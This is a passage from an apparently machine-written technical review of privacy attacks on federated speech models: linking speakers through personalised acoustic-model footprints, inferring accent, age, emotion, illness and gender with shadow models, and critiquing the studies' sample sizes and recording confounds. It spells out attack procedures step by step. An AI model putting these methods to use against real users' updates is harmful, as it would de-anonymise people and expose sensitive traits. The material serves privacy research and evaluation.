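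Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, give the general formula for precision, the share of positive guesses that are correct:

precision = TPR / (TPR + γ × FPR)

γ is the number of non-targets for each target. With γ = 9,999, precision is 0.99/(0.99 + 99.99), or about 1%. An evaluation with equal numbers of targets and non-targets has γ = 1, so the same attack would have a precision of 99%.

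The attacker can set a stricter threshold than the one at which the two error rates are equal. Doing so misses some true matches but produces far fewer false ones. The miss rates in the last two rows are invented, because the number of true matches lost at a stricter threshold depends on the attack.

| Pool | False matches | Misses | Expected right matches | Expected wrong matches | Chance that a match is right |
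|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 1% | 0.99 | 100 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 10% | 0.90 | 1.0 | 47% |
| 10,000 | 0.001% | 30% | 0.70 | 0.10 | 88% |

An EER alone isn't enough to determine whether an attack can reach the last row. Two attacks with an EER of 1% could perform very differently at strict thresholds, and a small test can't measure the difference. Tomashenko and colleagues used 10,000 different-speaker pairs, so a single false match gave a rate of 0.01%. Measuring a rate of 0.001% takes at least several hundred thousand pairs.

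An attacker that knows the target's country or can infer their accent might also cut the pool from 10,000 candidates to 100 before matching, which raises the chance that a match is right from 1% to 50%. The country setting that made the accent guess worthless would be very useful for narrowing the pool.

In practice, the attacker also has to choose its threshold without knowing the right answers. Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, tested LiRA, a leading attack, under this restriction. LiRA trains many copies of a model, some with a given record and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles. The researchers gave the attacker 256 such copies, made it set its threshold using those copies, and assumed that at most 10% of the candidates were members. Precision often fell from nearly perfect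 to much lower, especially when the target model's training included standard measures against overfitting. It's unclear how much those measures would help a model fine-tuned on only a few minutes of one person's speech.

### Averages hide the most exposed users

Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. Attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of users and is right half the time about everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time about any user. Their average accuracy is the same, but B is useless, while A is a serious privacy breach for one user in a thousand.

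Even the true-positive rate (TPR) at a low false-positive rate (FPR) is an average over all the records. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) give the example of an absurd defence that reveals whether one particular person is in the training data and nothing about anybody else. In a data set with |D| records, no attack on it can have a TPR above FPR + 1/|D|. The defence therefore looks better as the data set grows, even though that person has no privacy.

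In ordinary models, an attack's average success rate can also hide a much higher risk to individual records. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 image classifiers, each trained on a random half of a standard collection, to calculate a separate true-positive rate for every picture. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 4% of members overall, but its true-positive rate for the most exposed picture was 99.9%. The most exposed pictures were mislabelled, ambiguous or unusual, such as a boat on land. In federated learning, speakers who sound unlike the other clients may be similarly exposed, though this experiment didn't test that.

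Identifying which users are exposed takes more than one trained model. Jebreel and colleagues found that the records an attack flags at a very strict threshold change a lot from one training run to the next, while the ranking of all records by score is more stable. A company that runs one attack and protects only the users it flags will therefore probably miss other exposed users.

### Checks to apply to an attack paper

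- **Baseline.** Find out what an attacker could have guessed without the update, using the same prior knowledge. At a minimum, compare accuracy or purity with the majority share.
- **Sample size.** Count people, not recordings. If an attack gets 18 of 20 speakers right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The best EER that Tomashenko and colleagues reported, 0.86%, rests on only four or five missed pairs.
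- **Matched recording conditions.** Mdhaffar and colleagues made two models per speaker by splitting the speaker's audio from TED talks, so the two halves may share a room and a microphone, and the attack may partly recognise those. This matters less for linking updates from one phone, which has the same microphone every time. It matters a lot if the attacker wants to match a phone's update to a public recording.
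- **Attacker's prior data.** Check how many labelled examples the attacker had, and whether they came from the same source as the targets. An attack that needs 1,300 labelled personalised models is harder to carry out than one that needs a few public recordings.
- **Number of local steps.** Check whether the client took one training step or hundreds, and on how much data, since extra steps make reconstruction harder but may make the speaker easier to recognise.

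## Recognising a speaker from a personalised speech model

The acoustic model in a speech recogniser takes in audio in short frames, usually a hundred a second, and estimates which speech sound the person is making in each frame. Other parts of the recogniser assemble the sounds into words. People pronounce the same vowel differently, so training an acoustic model for a few minutes on one person's recordings makes it better at recognising that person's speech.

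Researchers in Avignon and Lille measured the gain from personalising speech models in *Study on Acoustic Model Personalization in a Context of Collaborative Learning*. With less than five minutes of speech per speaker, their approach cut the share of wrong words on one test set from 14.84% to 13.45%. It worked best when it averaged models fine-tuned on several speakers, which required the speakers to exchange their models. In two 2021 papers, the same group examined what those models reveal about the people who trained them.

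Both papers use TED-LIUM 3, a public collection of TED talk recordings, and an acoustic model with 13 hidden layers of 512 units and about 14 million weights. The researchers trained a global model on 200 hours of talks, then fine-tuned copies of it on hundreds of other speakers. For each speaker with enough audio, the researchers made two personalised models from separate stretches of it. The attacker has to work out that both models come from the same speaker.

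### Comparing how two models react to the same audio

Tomashenko and colleagues start with an "Indicator set" of 320 utterances, 32 minutes of speech in total. It contains ten utterances from each of 32 TED speakers whose recordings were not used to train the global model or the personalised ones. The attacker then takes three steps for each personalised model.

1. Choose a hidden layer, h, and run the Indicator set through the global model and the personalised model. For every frame, the layer outputs 512 numbers, one per unit.
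2. Subtract the global model's output from the personalised model's, unit by unit. The speech is the same in both runs, so any difference comes from the fine-tuning.
3. Calculate the mean of each unit's differences over all the frames, and their standard deviation, which measures how much the differences vary from frame to frame.

This gives two lists of 512 numbers, the means μ and the standard deviations σ, which together make up the model's footprint. If fine-tuning raises one unit's output by 0.5 on every frame, that unit's mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is zero. If fine-tuning raises the output by 0.5 on vowels and lowers it by 0.5 on consonants, and half the frames are vowels, the mean is zero and the standard deviation is 0.5. An attacker who kept only the means would miss the second change.

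The attacker then calculates a distance between the footprints of two personalised models, i and k:

ρ(i, k) = α_μ ‖μ_i − μ_k‖ / (‖μ_i‖ ‖μ_k‖) + α_σ ‖σ_i − σ_k‖ / (‖σ_i‖ ‖σ_k‖)

Here ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in x. Tomashenko and colleagues set α_μ to 1 and α_σ to 10 in all their experiments. The smaller the distance, the more likely it is that both models were trained on the same person's speech.

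For example, suppose a layer has two units and the attacker compares only their standard deviations, which are (0.30, 0.10) in model A, (0.28, 0.12) in model B and (0.10, 0.30) in model C. A and B differ by (0.02, −0.02), which has a length of 0.028. Dividing this by the product of the lengths of A and B, 0.316 and 0.305, gives a distance of about 0.29. A and C differ by (0.20, −0.20), which has a length of 0.283, and both have a length of 0.316, so their distance is about 2.83. The attacker would link A to B and not to C.

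Dividing by both lengths also makes two models that changed a lot in training look more alike than two that changed a little. If the standard deviations of A and C were twice as large, the pattern would be the same but the distance would fall from 2.83 to 1.41.

The attack's equal error rate (EER), where chance is 50%, depends heavily on which layer the attacker chooses. Tomashenko, Mdhaffar and colleagues (2022), in *On speaker verification from the neural network footprint of personalized acoustic models*, a French version of the same work, reported it for each layer:

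| Hidden layer | EER |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86% |
| 2 | 8.41% |
| 3 | 12.97% |
| 4 | 7.94% |
| 5 | 7.11% |
| 6 | 7.98% |
| 7 | 8.86% |
| 8 | 11.98% |
| 9 | 13.17% |
| 10 | 14.15% |
| 11 | 16.08% |
| 12 | 18.96% |
| 13 | 20.51% |

The attack does far better than chance even with the worst layer, but it does best with layer 1, where the EER is about an eighth of the next best layer's. At layer 1, the attack worked best using the standard deviations alone, while at every other layer it worked best using both the means and the standard deviations. The means alone did worse at layer 1 than at almost any other layer.

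The researchers also trained a neural network to recognise speakers from the differences in step 2. Running the Indicator set through 1,300 personalised models with known speakers produced about 693 hours of training data. The network learned to name the speaker behind each model, and the attacker then used its internal summary of a model to compare speakers who were not in its training data. This reduced the EER from 7.11% to 1.94% at layer 5 but raised it from 0.86% to 12.31% at layer 1. Tomashenko and colleagues suspected that layer 1 made the 736 training speakers so easy to tell apart that the network memorised them and learned little about speakers in general.

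An attacker therefore needs labelled models to get a low EER at layer 5, but not at layer 1. It still has to know to use layer 1, which it could probably find out by fine-tuning the global model on a few public recordings and testing each layer.

The published results give only EERs, and attacks with similar EERs can differ widely at a strict threshold. In *VoxGuard* (2025), a study of attacks on anonymised speech, two attackers had EERs of 36.3% and 35.1%. At a threshold that allowed one false match in 10,000, the first found about 0.18% of the true matches and the second found 18.8%. The footprint attack's EER is much lower than either, but its performance at such a strict threshold is unknown.

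The attack needs no recording of the target's voice, so a company could use it on models it already holds. For example, if someone closes a voice assistant account and opens a new one under another name, a company that kept the old model could compare its footprint with those of new users' models and perhaps connect the two accounts.

### Reading the weights alone

Mdhaffar and colleagues looked for the speaker directly in the changed weights, without running audio through the models. This is hard because a middle layer of the network has nearly 800,000 weights, and they had only 926 personalised models, from 463 speakers, to learn from. A network trained to name the 463 speakers would have had two examples of each.

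They therefore sorted the speakers into 20 groups with similar voices and trained the network on the easier task of predicting the group, which gave it about 46 examples of each. To fit the network in memory, they divided the weights into 512 blocks, one for each unit of the layer. Each block had its own small set of connections, and the network combined the results afterwards. After training, they used the 100 numbers the network calculated just before its final answer as a description of the speaker, and compared two descriptions by the angle between them.

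The finished attack uses only the model's weights, but the attacker needs audio to build it because the voice groups come from recordings of the training speakers.

Mdhaffar and colleagues tested the attack on 581 speakers whose models the network had not trained on. They compared each speaker's first model with everyone's second model, which gave 581 true pairs and 336,980 false ones. The ninth layer gave the lowest EER, 9.07%. When they trained on these 581 speakers instead and tested on the other group, the EER was 10%. At the 9.07% threshold, an attacker looking for one person's second model among the 581 would flag the right one 91% of the time, along with about 53 wrong ones. This would narrow the search a lot but would rarely single out the right model.

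The trained version of the footprint attack did considerably better, with an EER of 1.94%, although it had only about 40% more models to learn from. The tests used different pairs of models, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, it makes sense that running audio through a model would help, because many different weight changes can have nearly the same effect on a layer's output, and the footprint measures that effect.

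Without a trained network, the weights were almost useless, with an EER of about 48%. Akani (2021) had reached a similar result in *Distributed learning for speech recognition in the context of privacy protection*. Akani took one speaker's model and ranked 50 others, one of them from the same speaker, by how close their weights were to it. The matching model's average rank was between 18th and 24th, depending on the layer and the amount of training, compared with 25.5 for a random order. Akani concluded that the weights did not contain enough information to identify a speaker, but the later EER of 9.07% shows that they did.

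### The speaker description in the input

Both acoustic models receive a description of the speaker along with the sound. For each frame, the network takes in 40 numbers that describe the sound and 100 numbers called an i-vector. An i-vector summarises how a recording differs from average speech. To make one, engineers first fit a statistical model to recordings of many people and write its settings as a long list of numbers, m. For a new recording, they estimate how the list would have to shift:

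s = m + Tw

Each column of the matrix T represents a common way in which recordings differ, and engineers estimate these columns from a large collection of recordings. The i-vector, w, measures how much of each difference this recording has. Researchers developed i-vectors to recognise speakers, then used them in speech recognition because a network can adjust to a voice more easily if it has a description of that voice. But recordings also differ in their microphones and rooms, so an i-vector describes those as well as the voice.

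Tomashenko and colleagues suggested that the i-vectors might explain the very low EER at layer 1, since that is where they enter the network. The arithmetic of training makes this plausible. A weight that connects an i-vector number to a unit changes in proportion to that number and to the unit's error signal. If a speaker's i-vector is (2, −1) and the learning rate is 0.1, the two weights into a unit with an error signal of 0.5 change by (−0.10, +0.05), and those into a unit with an error signal of −1.5 change by (+0.30, −0.15). Both changes have the same 2 to −1 ratio as the i-vector, so anyone who has the update can work out the i-vector except for its scale. In real training the match would be less exact, partly because the researchers also trained on sped-up and slowed-down copies of the audio, which have slightly different i-vectors.

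The results of Mdhaffar and colleagues don't fit this explanation well. If the weights of layer 1 contained a readable copy of the i-vector, an attack on the weights should have worked best there, especially since the researchers had used i-vectors to define their 20 voice groups. Instead, they found speaker identity mainly in layers 5 to 9. Their network may have missed the copy, or the low EER at layer 1 may have another cause. Training the same acoustic model without i-vectors and repeating both attacks would show which is true, but neither paper includes that experiment.

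Until someone tests a recogniser without i-vectors, 0.86% is best treated as a result for recognisers that use them. Without layer 1, the footprint attack's best EER is 7.11%, or 1.94% for an attacker with 1,300 labelled models. Those figures may also partly depend on the i-vectors, because the input to layer 1 affects every layer above it.

### Two halves of one talk

At every layer, an attack could succeed partly by recognising the recording rather than the speaker, because the two models in a matching pair may have trained on two halves of the same talk, with the same room, microphone and sound engineer.

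The make-up of the collection shows that most pairs of models came from a single talk. *TED-LIUM 3* (Hernandez, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018) describes the part designed for adapting models to speakers, which has 1,938 speakers and 2,281 talks for training. There are 343 more talks than speakers, so at most 343 people gave more than one. Mdhaffar and colleagues made pairs of models for 1,044 speakers. Even if all 343 were among them, at least 701 of the pairs, or 67%, come from a single talk.

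The true share is probably close to 100%, because both papers seem to count talks as speakers. Mdhaffar and colleagues list 2,295 speakers, and the three sets that Tomashenko and colleagues used for training and attacks add up to 2,250. According to Hernandez and colleagues, the whole collection has only 2,028 speakers, who gave 2,351 talks. One of the sets used by Mdhaffar and colleagues has 765 "speakers", and Akani had worked with a third of the collection, made up of 765 talks by 644 people.

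The speaker labels in the data could easily cause this. The collection's example record on Hugging Face has the speaker label "PaulaScher_2008P", which is also the name of the audio file. If Paula Scher had given another talk in a different year, that talk would presumably have a different label, and counting labels would count her twice.

It would also mean that a few pairs counted as different speakers came from the same person. These would be too small a fraction of the total to change an EER of several percent, but at a very strict threshold, some of the matches counted as false might be correct.

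The results have some value despite the shared recordings. Talks at the same TED conference share a stage and equipment, so some different-speaker pairs probably had matching rooms and microphones too, yet the attack still told most pairs apart.

Akani's internship produced more direct evidence, using a different kind of network from the 2021 papers. Akani split each talk into sessions of about 200 seconds, fine-tuned a model on each, and clustered the resulting 2,745 models by their weights. With one method, 528 of the 611 clusters contained models from only one talk, and 545 contained models from only one speaker. The 17 additional clusters must each have contained models from two or more talks by the same person.

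That leaves 83 clusters that mixed talks, and 17 of them (about one in five) contained talks by only one person. If the weights recorded only the room and the microphone, this would almost never happen with 644 people to choose from. Something about the person must have carried over from one talk to another. But 17 clusters are few, and they don't show how much higher the EER would be if the two models in every pair came from different talks.

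Akani's clustering also did much better than the ranking test on the same collection, where the right model's rank was close to chance. Akani didn't explain the difference.

The collection has enough speakers with more than one talk for a proper test. A researcher could fine-tune one model per talk for these speakers and measure the EER on pairs from different talks. This test does not appear to have been published.

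The published EERs may underestimate an attacker's error even when the attacker links two updates from the same phone, with the same microphone. People use their phones in kitchens, cars and streets, so the recordings used to train those updates vary much more than two halves of a talk do.

### Speech models without i-vectors

Nguyen, Mdhaffar and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning for ASR based on Wav2vec 2.0*, repeated the footprint attack on wav2vec 2.0, a newer kind of speech model that learns from large amounts of untranscribed speech before it is trained to recognise words. Its input is raw audio, without an i-vector. They simulated federated learning with 1,943 TED speakers as clients. In each round, 20 clients trained the model on their own audio for 20 passes and sent back the results.

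The attacker in this study has about five minutes of a known person's speech and no model from that person. It fine-tunes the round's global model on the speech, takes the footprint of the fine-tuned model, and compares it with the footprint of each model clients sent in the same round. A match identifies a client by name, which is a more serious threat than linkage for anyone whose voice is public.

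Nguyen and colleagues also used a simpler footprint, which kept only the means. They compared two footprints by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. If the three pairs of numbers from the earlier example were means, the cosine would be 0.997 for A and B and 0.6 for A and C. Doubling all the numbers would not change either cosine, so this measure avoids the side effect of the earlier formula.

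In layers 2 to 6, the equal error rate (EER) was between 5% and 20%, depending on the round, and was generally higher in the upper layers. The attack also tended to be less accurate in later rounds, perhaps because the global model has less to learn from each speaker as it improves, so the update carries a fainter trace of them. But each round had only about 15 true pairs on average, so a single missed pair changes the miss rate by almost seven percentage points, and a trend across five rounds could easily be noise. The last round attacked was the 30th, and the model did not reach its best accuracy until the 85th, so the risk at that stage is unknown.

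This study largely answers the objection about i-vectors, because the attack worked on a model that doesn't use them. The objection about recordings still applies, because the researchers gave the attacker five minutes of each speaker's audio and trained the client model on the rest. Most speakers in the collection gave only one talk, so their audio in both sets came from the same recording.

All three studies compare models that started from the same global model. In practice, a phone may take part in training rounds months apart, and the global model changes in between. An attacker with a recording of the speaker's voice can get around this by fine-tuning each round's global model on the recording. An attacker with only the two updates would have to compare footprints from different starting points, and nobody seems to have tested how well that works.

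Later research on newer speech models has looked at other kinds of leak. *Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models* (Al-Ali, Ghavamipour and colleagues, 2025) attacked wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and Whisper. It used a distance formula much like that of Tomashenko and colleagues, but to infer speakers' traits rather than to link models to each other. *Hearing the Whispers* (2026) studied models fine-tuned to generate speech in a particular person's voice. An attacker who could only query such a model, but had a recording of the person, could usually tell whether that person's voice was in the training data. The AUC stayed above 0.80, where 0.5 is chance. This membership inference test doesn't show whether two models came from the same speaker.

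As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an attempt to link speakers from LoRA adapters. The footprint attack would need no changes, since the server can rebuild the personalised model from the adapter and run the Indicator set through it. An adapter's small size is unlikely to give much protection. A rank-8 adapter for a middle layer of the 2021 acoustic model would have 16,384 numbers, and a footprint of 1,024 numbers was enough to link speakers.

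The closest evidence comes from text, where *LoRA-Leak* reports an AUC of 0.775 for inferring which texts were in an adapter's training data, even under cautious training settings. The attacks worked better when they used the original model as a reference, and the footprint attack depends on the same comparison.

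## Inferring accent, age, emotion and illness from speech models

An attacker who has a stranger's personalised model but no recording of them has nothing to link the model to. The attacker can still try to infer the stranger's traits by training their own models for comparison.

The attacker fine-tunes a separate copy of the global model, θ0, on each of many public recordings labelled with the speaker's traits. Each copy, called a shadow model, approximates the model that a client with the same trait would send back. The attacker then compares a real client's model with the shadow models from each group and picks the group that the client's model most resembles.

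### Four numbers per tensor

Al-Ali and colleagues used a simple version of this method. Their attacker is an honest-but-curious server, and each client fine-tunes its model on a single utterance. They attacked Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT, which were trained on 960 hours of English audiobooks read by native speakers, and Whisper, which was trained on 680,000 hours of speech in many languages. The attack infers an accent, for example, in four steps.

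1. Fine-tune a copy of θ0 on each labelled public recording.
2. Summarise each of these shadow models. A model stores its weights in blocks called tensors, such as the matrix that connects one layer to the next. For each tensor, calculate the mean, the standard deviation, the smallest weight and the largest, and join all the results into one list, z. This reduces Whisper's 244 million weights to 1,916 numbers.
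3. Average the lists of all the shadow models in the same class, c, to get a typical list for that class, z̄_c.
4. Calculate the list for the target's model, z_s, and choose the class with the smallest distance:

‖z_s − z̄_c‖ / (‖z_s‖ ‖z̄_c‖)

The attacker only has to calculate averages, so it can work with very few examples. In one experiment it had 15 recordings per accent.

The paper is inconsistent about step 2. According to the abstract, the attack works on "weight differentials", which would be the update, θ1 − θ0, but the formula computes the four statistics from the fine-tuned model's weights. The two versions can give different results. Suppose a tensor has four weights, −0.4, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. One user's speech changes them by +0.02, −0.02, +0.02 and −0.02, and another's changes them by the opposite amounts. Both sets of changes have the same mean, standard deviation, minimum and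 maximum, so an attack on the differences couldn't tell the users apart. An attack on the weights could, because they now run from −0.38 to 0.38 for the first user and from −0.42 to 0.42 for the second. But if a third user's speech swapped the two middle weights, the four statistics of the weights would stay the same, and only an attack on the differences could detect the change.

The paper also doesn't give the learning rate or the number of training steps, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess them.

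### Results and sample sizes

The table shows how often the attack chose the right class. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, or 53% for dysarthria, a disorder of the muscles used in speech.

| Trait | Speakers | Wav2Vec2 | HuBERT | Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accent: native or non-native English | 200 | 100% | 80% | 93% |
| Age: 18–24 or 35–44 | 70 men | 100% | 97% | 94% |
| Dysarthria: present or absent | 15 | 59% | 76% | 81% |
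| Emotion: calm or angry | 24 actors | 52% | 67% | 83% |
| Emotion: happy or sad | 24 actors | 50% | 54% | 75% |
| Emotion: calm or fearful | 24 actors | 46% | 48% | 73% |
| Gender: male or female | 200 | 64% | 63% | 46% |

Some of these figures are very uncertain. The gender and accent experiments kept a quarter of the speakers, 50 people, for testing. Getting 32 of 50 right, or 64%, is consistent with a true rate from 49% to 77%, so the attack may have learned nothing about gender. For dysarthria, the researchers used ten utterances from each of 15 people. Utterances from the same person resemble each other, so the effective sample is closer to 15 than to 150. Getting 12 of 15 people right would be consistent with a true rate from 52% to 96%.

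The emotion experiments used 48 recordings for each pair of emotions, one of each emotion from each actor. This is a good design because every actor appears in both classes, so differences between actors' voices or microphones can't help the attacker. Whisper's 75% for happy and sad is consistent with a true rate of 60% to 86%, so the attack probably does better than chance. But the actors were performing a fixed sentence, and real feelings are harder to recognise. In *Vox-Profile* (Feng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the best classifier with access to the audio scored only 0.42 out of 1 at naming emotions in podcast recordings.

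### Age or microphone?

The small sample can't explain the age result. If the attack's true accuracy on Wav2Vec2 were 90%, it would classify all 70 men correctly less than once in 1,500 attempts.

Classifiers that work directly from the audio don't predict age well. The best one in *Vox-Profile* put 69.5% of speakers in the right one of three age groups (under 30, 30 to 60, and over 60). According to the same study, voices are fairly stable from about 18 to 60, a range that includes both of the age groups in the attack. Rahman, Larson and Tejedor-Garcia (2026), in *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective*, also used three age groups. From one utterance, their classifier was right 76% of the time, compared with 71% for random guesses weighted by group size.

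Leaving out everyone aged 25 to 34 made the attack's task easier. Results from *VoxKnesset* (Marmor, Zulti and colleagues, 2026) can be used to allow for this. Its best models estimated age from ten seconds of audio with an average error of 4.6 to 7.3 years, depending on the collection. If those errors follow a bell curve and the speakers' ages are spread evenly within each group, a classifier with that error would put between 84% and 93% of people in the right group. The attack was right 94% to 100% of the time, after training on only 56 men in each test. Either this very simple attack estimates age unusually well, or it is using something in the recordings other than the voice.

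The recordings came from the Speech Accent Archive, a public collection in which everyone reads the same text. Weinberger (2015) reports in *Speech Accent Archive* that speakers sat in a quiet room, 8 to 10 inches from the microphone. The collectors made many of the recordings with one of two Sony recorders, each with a different microphone, and researchers elsewhere used their own equipment. According to George Mason University's *Accent Archive Project*, people all over the world send in samples.

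If most of the men aged 18 to 24 were students recorded at the university and most of the older men were recorded elsewhere, an attack that recognised the university's microphone would appear to detect age. Nobody has shown that the archive has this pattern, but it requires remote researchers to name their recording device, so someone could check.

Reading speed is another possible clue, because the length of a recording would depend on how fast the person read. Al-Ali and colleagues describe the text as a sentence, but the archive's script is a 69-word paragraph, and audEERING's *speech accent archive* page lists recordings of about 16 to 107 seconds. A client that fine-tuned on a whole recording therefore used more speech than "a single utterance" suggests.

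Speech models can pick up recording conditions. In *All I Hear is Noise*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) removed the speech from recordings of people who stutter, leaving only the silence. A classifier using wav2vec 2.0 features could still tell where each recording was made. Its F1 score was 0.89, compared with 0.85 on the full recordings. (F1 combines precision with the share of cases found, and 1 is perfect.)

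Age estimates from audio may reflect something other than ageing. Marmor and colleagues tested their models on members of the Israeli parliament, some recorded over as many as 15 years. Models that had learned age by comparing different people predicted that a speaker had aged only one or two years, however far apart the recordings were. Marmor and colleagues describe separating changes in the recording equipment from changes in the voice as an open problem.

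Two experiments would help show whether the attack recognises recording equipment rather than traits of the speaker. One is to build the shadow models from one collection of recordings and test the attack on client models fine-tuned on another. The other is to fine-tune client models on only the silent parts of recordings and see whether the attack still works. If the attack recognises equipment, it will do much worse on real phones, because the attacker's public recordings won't have been made with the users' microphones.

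### Noise in the dysarthria recordings

For dysarthria, there is direct evidence that the recordings differ. Al-Ali and colleagues used TORGO, a collection of speech from people with cerebral palsy or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis and from people without a speech disorder. In *On using the UA-Speech and TORGO databases*, Schu, Janbakhshi and Kodrasi (2022) estimated that the recordings of people with dysarthria were about six decibels noisier, relative to the speech, than those of people without it. They then trained seven kinds of classifier on the speech and on the gaps between speech. One classified every speaker correctly from the gaps, while the best result from the speech was 73%.

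The two classifiers based on wav2vec 2.0 were near chance on both, at 56% to 60%, close to the 59% that Al-Ali and colleagues got from wav2vec 2.0. Jouaiti and Ma, however, got an F1 score of 0.90 from the silent parts of TORGO using wav2vec 2.0 features, although they tested on only about three speakers. Noise could therefore explain the higher figures for HuBERT and Whisper, and there are no results for the attack on cleaner recordings to compare them with. Some of the difference may still be medical, since dysarthria affects breathing and a detector that removes speech may leave breaths in.

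### Accents the model already knows

Al-Ali and colleagues suggest that a trait leaks when the global model was trained on little speech with that trait, because unfamiliar speech changes the weights more and in more distinctive ways. To test this, they first extended the attack on Wav2Vec2 from two classes to ten accents, including Spanish, Arabic, Mandarin and Turkish. They built shadow models from 15 speakers per accent and tested the attack on 20 other speakers per accent. It was right at least 90% of the time for every accent, compared with about 10% for guessing.

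They then fine-tuned the global model on 137 recordings of the same ten accents from new speakers and repeated the attack. No accent scored above 0.2, so a small amount of varied training data had removed most of the leak.

The protection didn't extend to other accents. The researchers added five new ones, using six recordings per accent for the shadow models and 14 speakers per accent for testing. The attack identified every Japanese, Polish and Macedonian speaker, 93% of the Italians and 79% of the Germans.

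These results fit the explanation, but they have three weaknesses. The first is that all 137 recordings were of the same paragraph that the clients read. A model trained on 137 readings of one paragraph may transcribe it almost perfectly for anyone, and so learn little from a client's recordings. A user who said something else might leak as much as before. The speakers with the five new accents read the same paragraph and remained exposed, which would rule this out if the attack on them started from the retrained model. The paper implies that it did but doesn't say so.

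The explanation also predicts the wrong ranking of the three models. Whisper's training data probably included far more accents than HuBERT's audiobooks, but the attack distinguished native from non-native accents correctly 93% of the time for Whisper and 80% for HuBERT. With 50 test speakers, the gap could be due to chance, but there is no sign that Whisper's wider training protected speakers.

The accent results are suspiciously good for the same reason as the age results. Given the audio, the best classifier in *Vox-Profile* was right 75.8% of the time when choosing among 16 accents, and the one used by Rahman and colleagues was right 64% of the time when choosing among 29 nationalities. Part of the difference may be that accents are easier to compare when everyone reads the same text. But the archive's contributors presumably recorded many speakers near where they lived, so accent and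 equipment may be correlated. Retraining the global model on 137 of the archive's recordings would have fitted it to the equipment as well as the accents, so the experiment can't separate the two.

If the explanation is right, federated learning protects people unequally. People with rare accents or speech disorders send updates that reveal much more than those from people whose speech resembles the training data. They also have the most to gain from a personalised model. A company could reduce the leak by collecting speech from under-represented groups before federated training starts, but it would have to collect that speech centrally, and it can't anticipate every group. The leak should also shrink gradually during training as the model learns from more speakers of an accent, but the first speakers would already have sent their updates.

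A rare trait also helps identify a person more than a common one does. Rahman and colleagues described 72 celebrities by gender, age group, nationality and profession, and 39% had a combination that nobody else in the group shared. Classifiers that inferred these traits from the celebrities' recordings made many mistakes, but 32% of the celebrities still had a unique inferred profile. A much smaller share of people would be unique among millions of phone users, but a server usually has other information about a phone, such as its approximate location. Al-Ali and colleagues give the example of a speech disorder that could identify a single user when combined with location data.

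### Why studies disagree about gender

Gender is the easiest of these traits to detect in a voice. The best classifier in *Vox-Profile* identified it correctly 98% of the time. In *HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), nine audio language models, which take in sound and answer questions about it, averaged 93% accuracy on gender but only 31% on age. By contrast, the attack on fine-tuned weights was near-perfect on age and near chance on gender, although two studies from 2021 had inferred gender from speech models very accurately.

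Mdhaffar and colleagues inferred speakers' sex without shadow models. Using one layer at a time, they put each TED speaker's personalised model in its own cluster, then repeatedly merged the two clusters whose union would be least spread out until only two remained. The fifth layer gave a purity of 0.96 for men and women, where the lowest possible value was 0.72, and the first four layers also separated the sexes well.

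In the other study, *Attribute Inference Attack of Speech Emotion Recognition on Federated Learning*, Feng, Hashemi and colleagues (2021) trained a small network to recognise four emotions and tried to infer each client's gender from its updates. They used three collections of acted or improvised emotional speech. In each experiment, they used one collection as the clients' data and the other two to train the attacker's shadow models.

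1. The attacker trains five shadow models on its two collections, imitating the real federated training, and saves every update with the gender of the simulated client who sent it.
2. If clients send models after many steps (FedAvg), the attacker divides the change by the number of steps, T, and the learning rate: g′ = (θ0 − θ1)/(Tη). This gives an average gradient.
3. It trains a second network to predict gender from these gradients.
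4. It applies that network to updates from the real clients.

The researchers repeated this with six ways of turning audio into input features. The table shows the lowest and highest success rates.

| Clients' collection | Speakers | Speakers in the attacker's data | One gradient per client (FedSGD) | Many steps (FedAvg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | 10 | 103 | 82–95% | 79–94% |
| CREMA-D | 91 | 22 | 73–87% | 70–84% |
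| MSP-Improv | 12 | 101 | 88–97% | 80–94% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, or 53% for CREMA-D. The highest figures come from 10 and 12 people, each split into ten clients, so the CREMA-D row is the most reliable. Feng and colleagues thought its rates were lower because more speakers produced more varied updates. The attacker in that experiment also learned from 22 speakers instead of about 100, so an attacker with more data might have done better on CREMA-D too.

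This design avoids the main weakness of the age experiment. The attacker had no data from the collection it attacked, so it couldn't have relied on a quirk of one studio unless all three collections shared that quirk.

Nearly all the information was in the first layer. In one case, the attack was right 97% of the time using only that layer's gradients, 81% using the second layer's and 65% using the last layer's. As with the i-vectors in the TED models, the first layer's gradients closely reflect its input, here a description of the speech. The researchers had rescaled the features to give every speaker the same average, which removes simple differences such as a deeper voice. The attack must therefore have relied on subtler ones. Adding noise to the updates weakened the attack, but strong noise also made the emotion recogniser much worse.

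Al-Ali and colleagues may have found so little for several reasons. They suggest it is because the audiobooks include many men and women. But the global TED model had also trained on talks by 880 speakers, presumably including many of both sexes, and its updates still revealed gender.

The amount of training probably matters more. Each TED model was trained on five minutes of one person's speech, much more than one reading of the archive's paragraph. The emotion recogniser was trained from scratch, so it had a lot to learn from every client.

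Step 2 of the newer attack also discards most of the evidence by reducing each tensor to four statistics, which can show that a layer changed but not which of its weights did. If men's and women's speech changes different weights by similar amounts, the four statistics will be nearly the same for both. Mdhaffar and colleagues instead compared every weight in a layer, and Feng and colleagues gave their network each weight's gradient.

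The newer result is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuned speech models don't reveal speakers' gender. Running the clustering method or the footprint attack on the same fine-tuned Wav2Vec2 models would show whether the information is missing or the newer study's attack failed to detect it.

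## Recovering what a user said or typed

An attacker needs far more detail from an update to recover a recording or a message than to infer an accent. How much detail the update retains depends largely on how the client trained, which can range from a single step on one example to hundreds of steps on many.

### Searching for an input that fits

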